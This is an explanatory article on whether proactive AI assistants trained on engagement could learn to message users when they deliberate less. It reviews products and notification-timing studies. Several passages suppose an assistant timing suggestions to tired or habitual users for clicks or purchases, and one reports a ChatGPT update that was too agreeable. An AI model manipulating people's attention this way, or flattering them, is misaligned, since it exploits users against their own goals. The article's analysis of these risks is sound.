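# Does predicting when people will click make proactive AI assistants manipulative?

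## What are proactive AI assistants, and who decides when they write?

A proactive AI assistant starts a conversation or sends a message when nobody has asked it to at that moment. The first widely used chatbots only answered users. Since 2025, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google have released assistants that also write first, for instance to report a price drop, point out a calendar conflict or suggest something the user never requested.

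Suppose an assistant finds that a coat its user looked at last week now costs 20% less. It can send the same offer in the same words at 10 a.m., when the user is at a desk with the month's bills open, or at 11 p.m., when the user is in bed with a phone. This user has tapped on late messages more often than on morning ones, so an assistant trained to get taps would come to favour 11 p.m. The user may have more time to shop in the evening, or may be tired by then and buy things they later send back. The number of taps doesn't show which explanation is right. The question is whether training on clicks would lead assistants to write when people think less carefully and, if so, when that counts as manipulation and what could prevent it.

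Much of the relevant research concerns push notifications, short messages that an app's server sends to a phone and that the phone displays even when the app is closed. Phones and online services keep usage logs, which record when a person unlocks the phone, opens an app or clicks on something. Companies use these logs to measure engagement, which includes clicks, time spent, return visits and other interaction with a product. A model can also use them to predict, somewhat better than chance, when a person will act on a notification. Notification researchers call a moment when the person responds an "opportune moment," whether or not responding benefits them. A "low-deliberation moment" is one when a person is less likely than usual to weigh a choice against their own goals. In the coat example, 11 p.m. is the more opportune moment, but the log alone doesn't show whether it is also a low-deliberation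 moment.

### Clock, event or model

In the simplest arrangement, the user sets the time. Google added this option to its Gemini app in June 2025. *Plan ahead with scheduled actions in the Gemini app* (Citron, 2025) explains that a user can ask for a task at a specific time, such as a morning summary of the calendar and unread email, and manage these requests on a settings page. ChatGPT has a similar feature called scheduled tasks. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, free users can have three active tasks, each running at most once a day within "flexible scheduling windows", so the service apparently still has some control over the exact time.

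An event can determine when an assistant writes, as when an airline delays a flight and the assistant tells the passenger. Since August 2026, ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers have been able to write their own rules that start a task when a Gmail message arrives, someone posts in a chosen Slack channel, or a proposed code change on GitHub is updated.

When neither a schedule nor a rule sets the time, a model determines whether the assistant writes now, later or not at all. The late-night coat suggestion is an example.

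In practice the three overlap. If a shop cuts a price at 2 a.m., a message about it makes sense only from then on, but a model may still judge whether the user would care and whether to wait. How long it can wait depends on the news. A message about a delayed flight loses its value within hours, so the model has almost no choice about when to send it. A discount that lasts all week can be announced at any time in those seven days, and training on clicks could affect which time the model picks.

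### Five products

OpenAI released ChatGPT Pulse on 25 September 2025 as a preview for Pro subscribers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) describes software that researches topics overnight and delivers the results the next morning as a set of cards. OpenAI set a delivery time that was roughly the same for everyone and left the choice of topics to the model. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Pulse*, lists the signals used to choose topics, including stored memories, direct requests, news, connected apps and "card interactions", such as thumbs up and thumbs down. Asking a follow-up question about a card also added it to the user's chat history, which Pulse consulted on later nights. Engagement with one day's cards could therefore affect the next day's cards, but not when they arrived. OpenAI has since announced that it is retiring Pulse and told users to schedule a daily briefing instead.

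Its successor as OpenAI's main proactive product is the dot, an "always-on" agent that OpenAI announced on 29 September 2026 in *Introducing dots*. Each dot runs on a separate computer in the cloud, where it can browse the web, and OpenAI's plugins link it to over 4,000 apps, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. Between conversations it reviews those apps and runs scheduled checks, which Southern (2026) described as read-only in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*. Since late October, dots have also been able to text some American users through iMessage or RCS, the successor to SMS, and OpenAI promises proactive texts with updates that "may be relevant". That wording describes a judgement about relevance, not a fixed trigger. One example in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* is similar to the coat example,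 except that the user gets money back instead of spending it: a dot finds that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 as a separate app that people can also reach through WhatsApp. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the assistant keeps working after users close the app and messages them when something changes or when it needs approval, for example before a purchase. It also makes suggestions unprompted, without any such event, using details that the person may have mentioned only once. It might propose a menu for a dinner party or turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a shopping list. Meta describes in some detail the controls over apps, actions and memory, along with a full record of what Muse has done and plans to do,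 but it describes no setting for the hours when Muse may write.

Anthropic comes closest to describing a model that chooses when to write. Claude Duet, which opened as a research preview on 21 October 2026, sends a short brief each morning and then watches the user's connected apps through the day. Anthropic writes in *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) that it built Duet to judge "what needs you, what can wait" and when to consult the user before going ahead. Judging what can wait is a decision about timing. Claude has also offered optional break reminders and quiet hours since July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*, but it is unclear whether quiet hours hold back messages from Duet.

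Google's Gemini Tasks relies more visibly on events. *Google Messages gets Gemini Tasks integration for delivery updates* (Sood, 2026) reported that Gemini can text first about price drops, parcel deliveries, travel plans and upcoming subscription renewals, and can send a daily briefing. Users must first switch Tasks on. Google has also been developing Proactive Assistance, which would draw on much richer signals. *Here's your first look at Google's upcoming 'Proactive Assistance' feature for Gemini* (Android Authority, 2026) listed what is on the screen, incoming notifications and data from apps the user selects, all of which would be processed on the phone. In screenshots that PhoneArena described, Google promises recommendations at "the right moment".

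The products differ in the data they use, in what the user can change and in how they bring in money.

| Product | Data it draws on | What the user can adjust | Income | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Pulse | Past chats, memory, feedback, news; Gmail and Google Calendar if the user opts in | Topics, feedback history, app connections, on or off | Pro subscription | OpenAI |
| Dots | ChatGPT memory, connected apps | What the dot may do alone, app connections, pause | Paid personal and workplace plans | OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* |
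| Muse | Conversations, connected apps, saved Instagram posts | Access for each app, what it remembers, use of data for training | Free for most uses, with subscriptions for more | Meta |
| Claude Duet | Connected apps, including email | Which apps to connect; Duet asks before acting for the user | Pro and Max subscriptions | Anthropic |
| Gemini Tasks | Prices, deliveries, renewals and travel plans that it tracks | Tasks on or off, link to Google Messages | Free tier in six countries; further income unclear | Sood |

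Subscriptions give a company less reason to chase each click than advertising does. A subscriber pays the same whether they open three messages in a week or thirty, and every extra check uses computing power that the company has to pay for. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave that cost as a reason for first limiting dots to the Pro plan. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI extended dots to the cheaper Plus plan at no extra charge. But a subscriber who hardly notices the assistant may cancel, so the company still gains when subscribers notice it.

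Ortiz also described Wallet, a feature that lets American Plus users complete purchases inside ChatGPT after approving them. Muse can pay through Link, a service of the payments company Stripe. If an assistant's maker takes a share of such sales, it earns more when suggestions arrive at times when the user will buy, even if the user regrets the purchase a week later. Requiring approval guards against purchases the user never agreed to, but it does less about timing, because a tired user can approve a purchase at 11 p.m. as easily as click on a suggestion. Meta, which gets most of its income from advertising, promises that Muse does not share conversations or the data on its virtual machine with the company's ad systems. That promise covers data leaving Muse, but not data entering it, as in the Instagram example.

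### What the companies say they optimise for

OpenAI has published the most on this point. Seven weeks before Pulse appeared, the company wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that its goal "isn't to hold your attention". It said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a good sign. It also said it checks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that people come back to what is useful, and that it hopes satisfied users will subscribe for the long term.

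Return visits are also a form of engagement. When a chatbot only answers, users decide on their own to return, so a return is some evidence of how useful the last visit was. Once the assistant can write first, a well-timed message can also bring the user back, so the number of return visits depends partly on the assistant's usefulness and partly on its skill at getting a response. OpenAI has not said how it separates the two for dots.

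In the same statement, OpenAI acknowledged that an update earlier in 2025 had made ChatGPT too agreeable. It withdrew the update, changed how it uses feedback and said it was working on better ways to measure real usefulness over the long term, not just whether a user "liked the answer in the moment". The episode shows that a large developer had already seen users of its own product approve of answers that didn't really help them. But it concerned what the model said, so it is not direct evidence about when a model would message users.

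OpenAI presented Pulse as something that should not keep people scrolling. Each day's cards ended with a message saying there were no more, and unsaved cards expired daily. But the newsletter Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* called it "a new feed to scroll". The daily expiry fits both descriptions, because it limited the number of cards but also gave users a reason to look every day.

In the same launch post, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to deliver material "at the right moments throughout the day", such as a quick check before a meeting or a reminder to return to a draft. These examples tie the right moment to the user's own plans, and a calendar would be enough to find most such moments. But the phrase could equally mean the moment when the user is most likely to tap, and OpenAI did not say which measure it would use. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, OpenAI's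 Fidji Simo compared proactive AI to a good human assistant, who anticipates needs without waiting for instructions. A human assistant also chooses when to interrupt, but usually answers to the person they interrupt, whereas a system trained on clicks is judged by how many it gets.

OpenAI does disclose some related ways it uses people's behaviour. When it introduced reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions, it said it would keep tuning "when and how they show up" so that they feel natural and helpful. OpenAI also says that since August 2026, ChatGPT's plugin recommendations have favoured plugins that people keep using after installation. When it explained why it was merging Pulse into scheduled tasks, it cited strong engagement with tasks as a sign that people valued them.

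It is less clear how OpenAI uses reactions to the messages themselves. In an article reposted in techyes' *Openai really really wants you to start your day with chatgpt pulse*, an OpenAI spokesperson told a reporter that a user's feedback on Pulse would improve only that user's own Pulse, and that the consequences for training data were the same as for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. If a user leaves the setting "Improve the model for everyone" on, OpenAI uses Pulse interactions that enter the conversation history to improve ChatGPT. Both statements can be true if feedback adjusts one person's cards for the next day while conversations help train the general model, but neither covers the timing of messages.

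It is unknown whether any of these companies uses clicks to train the timing of its assistant's messages. OpenAI's launch and help pages for Pulse and Meta's announcement of Muse neither describe such training nor rule it out. There is also no known disclosure either way for dots, Duet or Gemini Tasks.

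## How well do usage logs predict that a person will act on a notification?

Without disclosures from the companies, research on phone notifications is the best guide to what training assistants on clicks could achieve. *Beyond Interruptibility* (Pielot, Cardoso and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a usage log could predict when people would open content that an app suggested. Most earlier researchers had studied only whether an alert would get a person's attention. Pielot and colleagues, who all worked at the telecoms company Telefónica at the time, wanted to predict when people would also engage with the content behind the alert, because many free apps depend on that for their income.

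### A mood survey with another purpose

More than 500 people in a Western European country joined the study and installed an app on their own Android phones. The researchers analysed the 337 who took part for at least ten days and gave at least 20 valid answers. These people took part for about four weeks on average. The app sent a notification that read "How do you feel?" about 10 to 15 times a day, at semi-random moments. Tapping it opened a mood questionnaire that took less than ten seconds to fill in. Below the questions, two buttons offered optional content, which the app picked at random from eight types, including games, news, a Wikipedia article and a trending video.

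Participants thought the study was about their moods, but the researchers wanted to know when people would press one of the two buttons. They tied payment to the questionnaire, paying everyone who answered it at least twice a day on 21 days, whether or not that person ever pressed a button. If they had paid people to open content, people might have opened it for the money, and if they had paid people just to install the app, some could have switched off its notifications and never seen the content.

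The data covered 78,930 notifications. People opened the questionnaire 30,689 times and went on to open content 3,367 times, or after 4.3% of all notifications. This is the base rate when nobody optimises the timing. If someone did not respond within ten minutes, the notification disappeared and the researchers counted it as a failure.

Meanwhile, the app logged more than 120 million events on the participants' phones. From these the researchers computed 197 features for each notification, which fall into five groups:

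- communication, such as the time since the last phone call (37 features)
- context, such as the hour, the distance from home and the noise level (73)
- demographics, meaning age and gender (2)
- phone status, such as the ringer mode and whether the battery was charging (13)
- usage patterns, such as the number of unlocks and app launches (72)

Many of the features had separate versions for the current moment, the last hour and the day since 5 a.m. None of the features described the suggested content, because the researchers wanted a model that would work for any kind of app.

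They then trained gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the results of many small decision trees. Each tree sorts the notifications by a few yes-or-no tests, such as whether the person had unlocked the phone in the last five minutes, and each new tree corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. To test the model, the researchers divided the data into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. They kept all of a person's notifications in the same part so that the model was never tested on anyone whose data it had trained on.

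### Thirteen failures for every success

The model picked 13,197 of the 78,930 moments as promising, and participants opened the content at 938 of them. Its precision, the share of picked moments at which the person responded, was therefore 7.1%. Its recall, the share of all 3,367 moments of response that it picked, was 27.9%. Picking 13,197 moments at random would have found about 563 of these, so the model found roughly 375 more. Pielot and colleagues report this as a 66.6% improvement over the base rate.

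But only 7.1% of the moments the model picked led to a response, compared with 3.7% of those it rejected, and the rejected moments included 2,429 at which people opened content. An app that followed the model would get a response to one message in 14 instead of one in 23. That could be worth a lot to a company that sends millions of messages a day, but the model's choice of a moment is very weak evidence that a particular person will respond then.

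Overall accuracy would be misleading here. A model that always predicted "no response" would be right 95.7% of the time, compared with 81% for the trained model, but it would never identify a good moment to send a notification.

No single feature was a strong predictor on its own. The strongest correlation the researchers report, between opening content and having recently unlocked the phone, was only 0.07, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The hour of the day was the second most useful feature in the model, but mainly because people opened less content between 7 and 8 a.m., and the rates were largely the same for the rest of the day. In the coat example from the introduction, the average participant would therefore probably have responded about as often at 10 a.m. as at 11 p.m., though a particular user may still have a strong habit of tapping late at night.

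### Who clicks and when they click

Pielot and colleagues noticed that their model kept picking moments for people who were not interested. Of the 337 participants, 80 never opened any content and 68 opened it only once. The results improved sharply after the researchers added four features describing how each participant had responded so far: the share of earlier notifications that led to opened content, the response to the most recent suggestion, and two running averages, one over the past few days and one over the last few notifications.

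| How moments are chosen | Notifications sent | Content opened | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every moment | 78,930 | 3,367 | 4.3% | 100% |
| Phone-use model (197 features) | 13,197 | 938 | 7.1% | 27.9% |
| Phone use plus past responses (201 features) | 8,331 | 1,819 | 21.8% | 54.0% |

A model can beat the base rate by learning who responds rather than when, so the fivefold gain in the last row can't be attributed to better timing alone. Suppose Ana and Ben each get 100 messages. Ana responds to 20, scattered at random through the day, and Ben responds to none, so their combined base rate is 10%. A model that uses only past responses will soon message only Ana and reach a precision of 20%. This is double the base rate, even though the model can't predict when Ana is likely to respond.

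Something similar probably happened in the study. The 148 people who opened content once or never account for 68 of the 3,367 successes, and the other 189 people account for the rest. If everyone received the same number of notifications, dropping those 148 people and notifying the others at random times would raise the success rate from 4.3% to about 7.5%. That is slightly better than the phone-use model achieved with all 197 features. Nobody knows at the start who these people will be, but their past responses soon make it clear.

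Adding past responses also led the model to pick fewer moments for many participants. The phone-use model picked at least 1% of the moments for every participant. With past responses included, the share fell below 1% for 45 participants and below 10% for 225, two-thirds of the group. Pielot and colleagues describe the new features as a way to match the number of picked moments to how often each person responds.

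So most of the jump from 7.1% to 21.8% probably comes from knowing who clicks. Some of it may come from timing, because the running averages could pick up a dull week or a free weekend when someone opens more than usual. The phone-use model's smaller gain also partly reflects differences between people. Age was among its 30 most useful features, with older participants slightly more likely to open content, and people also differ in how much they use their phones. Pielot and colleagues left testing how well the model works for each individual to future research, so we can't tell from their figures how much of either gain comes from timing.

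For manipulation, it matters whether a model learns who clicks or when a particular person clicks. A model that learns who clicks may spare uninterested people many messages, which Pielot and colleagues present as a benefit, but it may also concentrate messages on the people who find them hardest to resist. To find the moments when a particular person is easiest to persuade, a model would have to learn when that person clicks.

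The researchers acknowledge two of the study's other limits. They paid participants to answer questionnaires, so people had an incentive, absent in everyday life, to open notifications. The content also stayed hidden until participants pressed a button, so they decided whether to open "news" or "a game" without seeing the headline or the game. A real message about a coat names the coat and the discount, and how much the user wants the coat may matter far more than the time of day the message arrives.

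The researchers also calculated their results afterwards from recorded data, rather than by sending messages only at the moments the model picked. With the phone-use model, participants would then have received fewer than two notifications a day, and people may respond differently to messages that arrive less often.

### Notifications from people's own apps

Several of the same researchers studied a more natural situation in *Continual Prediction of Notification Attendance with Classical and Deep Network Approaches* (Katevas, Leontiadis and colleagues, 2017). They collected 446,268 notifications that 279 people received from their own apps over five weeks, and counted a notification as successful if the person opened the app within ten minutes. People did so for 59.1% of notifications from messaging apps, 24.8% from games, 17.5% from email and 12.5% from alerts.

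The predictions were measured by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen notification the person acted on than to a randomly chosen one they ignored. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

Katevas and colleagues reached an AUC of about 0.7, which means the model ranked roughly seven in ten such pairs correctly. They calculated the AUC separately for each person and each type of app, then averaged the results. Every comparison was therefore between two notifications from the same type of app on the same phone, so knowing that one person clicks more than another would not have helped. This makes the result much better evidence about when people respond than the 21.8% precision in the earlier study.

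The model did about as well for 25 people whose data the researchers had kept out of training. Gradient-boosted trees and a neural network that read the raw sequence of phone events performed almost equally well, and both relied most on recent notifications, app launches and screen activity. A company could therefore predict with modest accuracy when a new user will act on a notification, on the first day and before that user has responded to any.

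How useful an AUC of 0.7 is depends on the base rate. At one possible setting, the model of Katevas and colleagues finds 50% of the moments when people respond and wrongly picks 20% of the moments when they don't. The precision then follows from a formula:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

This gives a precision of about 78% for messaging apps, which have a base rate of 59.1%, and 45% for games. At a base rate of 4.3%, as in the study with the mood questionnaire, precision is about 10%. These figures assume that the same setting works equally well for every type of message, which is only roughly true. Still, they show that a model with the same skill can seem impressive for messages from friends and poor for unrequested suggestions, which make up many of the messages that assistants send.

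The result is also limited as evidence about timing, because the model can be counted as correct when the notification had no effect. Someone in the middle of a WhatsApp conversation will open WhatsApp again within ten minutes, whether or not a notification arrives, and the model can predict this from recent screen activity. A timing effect is the change in an outcome caused by sending the same message at one moment instead of another, and only an experiment can measure it reliably.

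In one large test, described by Pielot and colleagues, Okoshi and other researchers held back notifications from Yahoo! Japan until users reached a natural break in using their phones. Among more than 680,000 users, the average time before people responded fell from 54 to 27 minutes. The number of clicks also rose, but the increase was not statistically significant. Better timing may just bring forward clicks that would have happened anyway, so it is useful to separate the share of messages people respond to from how quickly they respond, as *Real-World Receptivity to Adaptive Mental Health Interventions* (2025) does in a study of mental health prompts.

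A lack of response in a log can also be misleading. *Window-Aware Scheduling for Health Messaging under Platform Delivery Constraints* (Adepoju, Omolaiye and colleagues, 2026) examined 98,607 messages that a health chatbot in Nigeria had sent to mothers over WhatsApp. WhatsApp lets organisations send freely worded messages only within 24 hours of the user's last message, and after that it accepts only templates that Meta has approved. None of the 35,500 freely worded messages sent in time failed, but at the 24-hour mark the failure rate jumped by 93 percentage points. A model trained on a log that recorded the failed messages as "sent" would predict that people who have been quiet for a day ignore messages, even though these people never received them.

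### From phone sensors to screenshots

The studies from 2017 used events such as unlocks and app launches, which show little about what a person is doing on the screen. In *Are You Killing Time?*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023) instead used screenshots to try to detect when people use their phones just to pass the time, hoping these moments would suit notifications. For 14 days, an app took a screenshot every five seconds while the phone was in use, and the 36 participants then labelled their own screenshots. They said they had been available for notifications in 82.2% of the screenshots from time-killing periods and 63.3% of the others.

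The model used 30 seconds of screenshots and sensor data at a time to identify when people were killing time, with a precision of 83% and an AUC of 0.72. About 70% of the test cases were time-killing, so a model that always answered "killing time" would have had a precision of 70%. The 83% is therefore not directly comparable with the 7.1% and 21.8% that Pielot and colleagues reached. The researchers also trained and tested the model on different periods from the same people, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would work for a new user. Participants said whether they were available, but the study did not measure whether people respond more to messages when they are killing time.

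By 2026, researchers had trained models on several kinds of phone data to predict which app someone will open next, or whether they consider their own phone use a problem. But according to *To Stop or Not to Stop* (2026), which reviews this research, nobody had yet tried to predict in real time how long a phone session would last.

A more ambitious goal is to predict everything a person is about to do. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, used about 1,800 hours of phone screenshots from 20 people, collected over a month in 2021. One AI model turned the screenshots into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions, such as opening a chat or scrolling through a list of houses. The researchers then trained another model, LongNAP, to read a person's last 16 actions, look up notes on that person's earlier behaviour and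 predict the next eight actions, which cover about two minutes on average.

A language model compared each prediction with what the person did and scored it from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 or above meant that the prediction contained broadly the right actions, although the details or the order could be wrong. LongNAP scored at least 0.5 in 17.1% of cases, and in about 26% of the cases where it was most confident. Guessing would almost never succeed, because people can do thousands of different things at any moment. LongNAP's average score was 0.38, compared with 0.27 for the best alternative, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash with examples from the same person's past.

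The distinction between predicting who will act and predicting when is less of a problem here, because Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the 20 people and tested it on that person's fourth week. Each prediction was therefore about changes in one person's behaviour. Personal history also mattered more than in the study by Katevas and colleagues. When Shaikh's team trained LongNAP on ten people and tested it on five others, its lead over Gemini shrank from 39% to 13%. The team used a fairly small model and ran out of budget before it had stopped improving, so current models could probably do better.

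LongNAP predicts what people will do, including what they wish they didn't do. It stored the note "Procrastinates heavily on paper writing and figures" about one user, and Shaikh and colleagues warn that such a person may not want an assistant that helps them procrastinate. They sent no messages in their study, but an assistant with the same information could predict when the user was about to give up on work and open YouTube.

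### An assistant that learns when to speak

*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on assistants. It describes Coco, a desktop assistant that monitors the screen and decides every few seconds whether to offer help. Coco treats a suggestion as well timed if the user engages with it and badly timed if the user rejects it. With these signals alone, Coco could learn to avoid rejection by staying silent, so it also looks back for moments when it said nothing and the user then got stuck, repeated the same step or asked an AI for help.

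Shao and colleagues first tested this on recordings of computer tasks, with an AI model playing four types of user. Before learning from feedback, one version of Coco found 17% of the moments when the simulated users wanted help. Afterwards it found 49%, and its precision rose from 42% to 48%. It also interrupted at about 25% of the moments when the simulated users wanted no help, up from about 5%, which the researchers describe as "slightly higher". The gains were large for a simulated user who was eager for help and small for one who was more reserved.

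Then ten people used Coco for a week on their own computers. The researchers measured its timing with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. They counted a thumbs-up as a success, a thumbs-down or a dismissed suggestion as a false alarm, and a direct request for help as a missed moment. The average score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. This evidence is promising but limited. No comparison group used a version of Coco without the learning, and six of the ten participants had a score of zero on the first day because Coco had not yet made a helpful suggestion. The score also leaves out moments when people wanted help but didn't ask for it.

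None of this recent research repeats the 2017 tests with current models, and the scores depend so much on the task and the base rate that comparing them directly would be meaningless. Timing also remains hard to predict, even with more data. In *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call predicting the exact next delivery time a "high-noise task", although they work with data from Douyin, a video app with more than a billion users.

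The kind of pattern a model can find has changed most. In 2017, the useful signals were minutes since the last unlock or the number of recent notifications. When one of Coco's developers used it for a week, it learned by the second day that a visible "TODO" often meant help was welcome. By the fifth day, it offered help when the developer was filling in such a gap and stayed silent when the developer was only reading through the document. Coco learns these rules from whether people accept its suggestions, and Shao and colleagues warn that continual learning of this kind "may reinforce undesirable behavioral patterns". The rules it learned that week concern the work on the screen and seem harmless, but if a user accepted suggestions more readily when tired, the same feedback would teach Coco to make more of them then.

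## Is a moment when people click a moment when they think less?

A model trained on clicks will favour moments of little thought only if people click more at those moments. Coco's developers did not test whether tired users accepted more of its suggestions, and a click alone does not show why someone clicked. The person may have just finished something, have their phone in hand and find the message interesting. Or they may be bored, tired or acting from habit, and would ignore the same message if they stopped to think about it.

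In their 2017 field study, Pielot and colleagues repeatedly told participants that the suggested content was optional, so they assumed that anyone who opened it was "doing it out of free will" and at a good moment. But someone can open a game without any outside pressure and still do it without thinking, just as people can pick up a phone to check the time and put it down ten minutes later.

Boredom, tiredness and habit may also affect deliberation differently. A bored person has attention to spare and might read the whole page about the coat, compare prices and decide against it. A tired person may want to compare prices but be unable to, and someone acting from habit may not notice that there is a decision to make.

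### What the useful features could mean

The features that predicted engagement in 2017 might show signs of either explanation, but their correlations with opening content were tiny. This is partly because people opened content after only 4.3% of notifications. With an outcome that rare, even a feature that perfectly separated successes from failures would have a correlation of only about 0.35.

As with AUC, it is easier to compare pairs of notifications, one that led to opened content and one that did not. A useless feature would have the higher value for the successful notification in half of these pairs. The percentages in this table are approximate and are calculated from the correlations Pielot and colleagues report.

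| Feature | Correlation | Successful notification compared with the other | If people are free and willing | If they are bored, tired or acting from habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time since the last unlock | −0.069 | Shorter in 60% of pairs | The phone is already in hand | They keep checking the phone |
| Share of the day spent at home | 0.034 | Larger in 55% | They are off work | They have little to do |
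| Notifications so far that day | −0.013 | Fewer in 52% | Little else competes for attention | The day is dull |
| Hour of the day | 0.011 | Later in 52% | Work is over | Tiredness has built up |
| Hours since the middle of the night | 0.008 | More in 51% | They are fully awake | Tiredness has built up |

Every row fits both explanations. Only recent unlocking predicts clicks much better than chance, and it mostly shows that people respond to a phone they are already using. The researchers describe all of these correlations as statistically significant, but with 78,930 notifications, a correlation of about 0.007 is enough to be significant. The correlations also pool all 337 participants, so the one for time at home may partly reflect which people click more often rather than when each person clicks.

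Tiredness doesn't explain the timing features well. If it drove the clicks, people should click more the longer they have been awake. Instead, engagement peaked six to seven hours after the middle of the night, which the researchers estimated from when the phone lay unused. For someone who sleeps from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., that is between 9 and 10 a.m. The hour of the day made little difference apart from the dip at 7 to 8 a.m. Pielot and colleagues also describe a study by Westermann and others of 126,000 users of a shopping brochure app, in which choosing the time of day for recommendations had virtually no effect on how fast people responded. Of these results, that is the closest to the coat example, and it provides no evidence that 11 p.m. is a more effective time to send a recommendation.

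The evidence on incoming messages is mixed too. In the 2017 study, researchers concluded that people engage more when they receive fewer messages and calls, and linked this to boredom. Participants opened more content on days with fewer notifications and when more time had passed since their last phone call. But they also opened more when they had recently received a text message, and that correlation (0.011) is about as strong as the one for notifications.

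The features together led the researchers to think that being at home in the evening makes people more open to suggestions. They based this partly on steady light levels, which are typical of artificial light but also of a phone in a pocket. Even if they are right, someone at home in the evening may finally have time to read or may be worn out.

### Boredom and mood

Some of the same researchers had earlier measured boredom directly. In *When Attention is not Scarce* (2015), Pielot, Dingler and colleagues asked 54 phone owners several times a day, for at least two weeks, how far they agreed with the statement "Right now, I feel bored." They used the 4,398 answers and a log of phone use to train a model to predict when each person was more bored than usual. The model reached an AUC of about 0.75. When it was set to find half of the bored moments, 62% of the moments it picked were correct,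 compared with 34.5% for picking at random.

They then installed the model on the phones of 16 other people. After someone turned on the screen, the app waited between ten seconds and five minutes and checked whether the model predicted boredom. If it did, the app sent a notification with the title of a recent article from BuzzFeed, a news and entertainment site. If it did not, the app sent a notification only one time in nine, so that people got similar numbers of notifications when the model predicted boredom and when it didn't.

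Over 12 days, the median click rate was 20.5% when the model predicted boredom and 8% when it did not. People also kept BuzzFeed open for at least 30 seconds after a median of 15% of notifications in the first case and 4% in the second, so the extra clicks were not just accidental.

This is the most direct evidence that a model can detect a state of mind from phone use and that people click more in that state. But Pielot and colleagues rightly call it preliminary, because it comes from only sixteen volunteers and the model was often wrong about who was bored. The researchers also could not assign boredom at random, so a free half-hour might explain both the clicks and the phone use that the model took for boredom. BuzzFeed's founder had described the site as designed to help people fight boredom, so a bored person who opens a light article there may be getting what they want. The result does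 not show that the same person would be more likely to buy a coat.

It is also unclear whether boredom makes people less careful. The 2015 paper describes boredom as a surplus of attention combined with an active search for stimulation. The extra attention should help someone weigh an offer, but the search for stimulation may lead them to accept things they would otherwise refuse. The paper cites an experiment in which people gave themselves electric shocks rather than sit alone with their thoughts for a few minutes. But it also suggests uses for boredom detection that would serve the user, such as offering a saved article, a to-do list or time for reflection.

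If boredom explained the clicks in the 2017 study, people's recent phone use should look similar when they are bored and when they open content, but it matches only partly. In both cases, people tended to have unlocked their phones recently and to have gone longer than usual without receiving a call. But bored people tended to have made a call more recently and gone longer without receiving a text message, while people who opened content tended to have gone longer without making a call and received a text more recently. Most of these correlations are small, and the two studies had different participants, so the mismatch may be partly chance. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people are bored when they are likely to click.

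Some researchers infer people's state of mind from when they respond to notifications. In *Is identifying boredom the answer to controlling the bombardment of notifications*, Kamal, Rextin and colleagues (2024) recorded how 20 people handled their notifications over three months. People responded faster at weekends and after noon, which the researchers took as a sign of boredom. Their app recorded notification titles, times and responses, but it never asked people whether they were bored. Having more free time could also explain why they responded faster at weekends.

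The evidence on mood is more complicated. *Too tense for candy crush* (Kushlev, Cardoso and Pielot, 2017) compared the moods that 337 people reported after 32,704 notifications with what they chose to open. The participants were apparently the same people as in the 2017 field study. People who felt calm were more likely to open something diverting, and people who felt good were less likely to take on something mentally demanding. People who felt energetic were less likely to respond to distractions at all. That last result is consistent with tired people clicking more, but people low in energy may equally be relaxed with nothing to do.

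The pattern with energy was different for health messages. In a study by Sarker and others, summarised by Pielot and colleagues, people were more available for health prompts when they felt happy or energetic than when they felt stressed. The state of mind in which people respond seems to depend on what the message offers. If an assistant sends many kinds of message, a model trained on clicks could learn to suggest exercise when the user feels energetic and videos when the user is low on energy.

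### Habit and meaningless use

Habit is closer to the worry about low deliberation, because people acting from habit often don't feel they are making a choice. For *Why Are Smartphones Disruptive?*, Heitmayer used wearable cameras to record 1,130 phone interactions by 37 people, then reviewed the footage with them. The recordings showed that routines and habits built up over time drove much of their phone use.

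A model can often tell whether people are using their phones for a specific goal (instrumental use) or out of habit or to pass the time (ritualistic use). For *Why would you do that?* (2016), Hiniker, Patel and colleagues logged the app use of 43 Android users for two weeks, asked them why they were using their phones and trained a model to distinguish the two kinds of use. It was right 77% of the time, and more than 97% of the time when it skipped the cases where its confidence was lower. They suggested recommender systems as one application. A year later, Pielot and colleagues still listed as an open question whether people respond more to messages during ritualistic use.

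How people feel about such use is better documented. *What Makes Smartphone Use Meaningful or Meaningless?* (Lukoff, Yu and colleagues, 2018) reports on a two-week study that logged 86,402 app uses by 45 American adults and asked them about 9,318 of those uses. Participants said they had a specific goal in 60.5% of cases and were browsing, exploring or passing the time in the rest. After some uses, they also rated how meaningfully they had spent their time, on a seven-point scale.

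People rated habitual use 0.68 points less meaningful than use with a goal, or about half a standard deviation, after the researchers adjusted for the type of activity and the time of day. They rated browsing social media 0.67 points lower than getting things done, and entertainment 0.56 points lower. In a survey at the end of the study, people mostly wanted to cut back on the activities they had rated as less meaningful.

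One interview participant gave an example of using her phone with little deliberation. She told her fiancé that she would not look at it while they watched television, but about ten minutes later she was holding it without having noticed, and he had to point it out. Lukoff and colleagues call this a loss of autonomy rather than a loss of self-control, because she did not struggle against temptation and then give in. If a notification arrived at such a moment, she might tap it almost without noticing.

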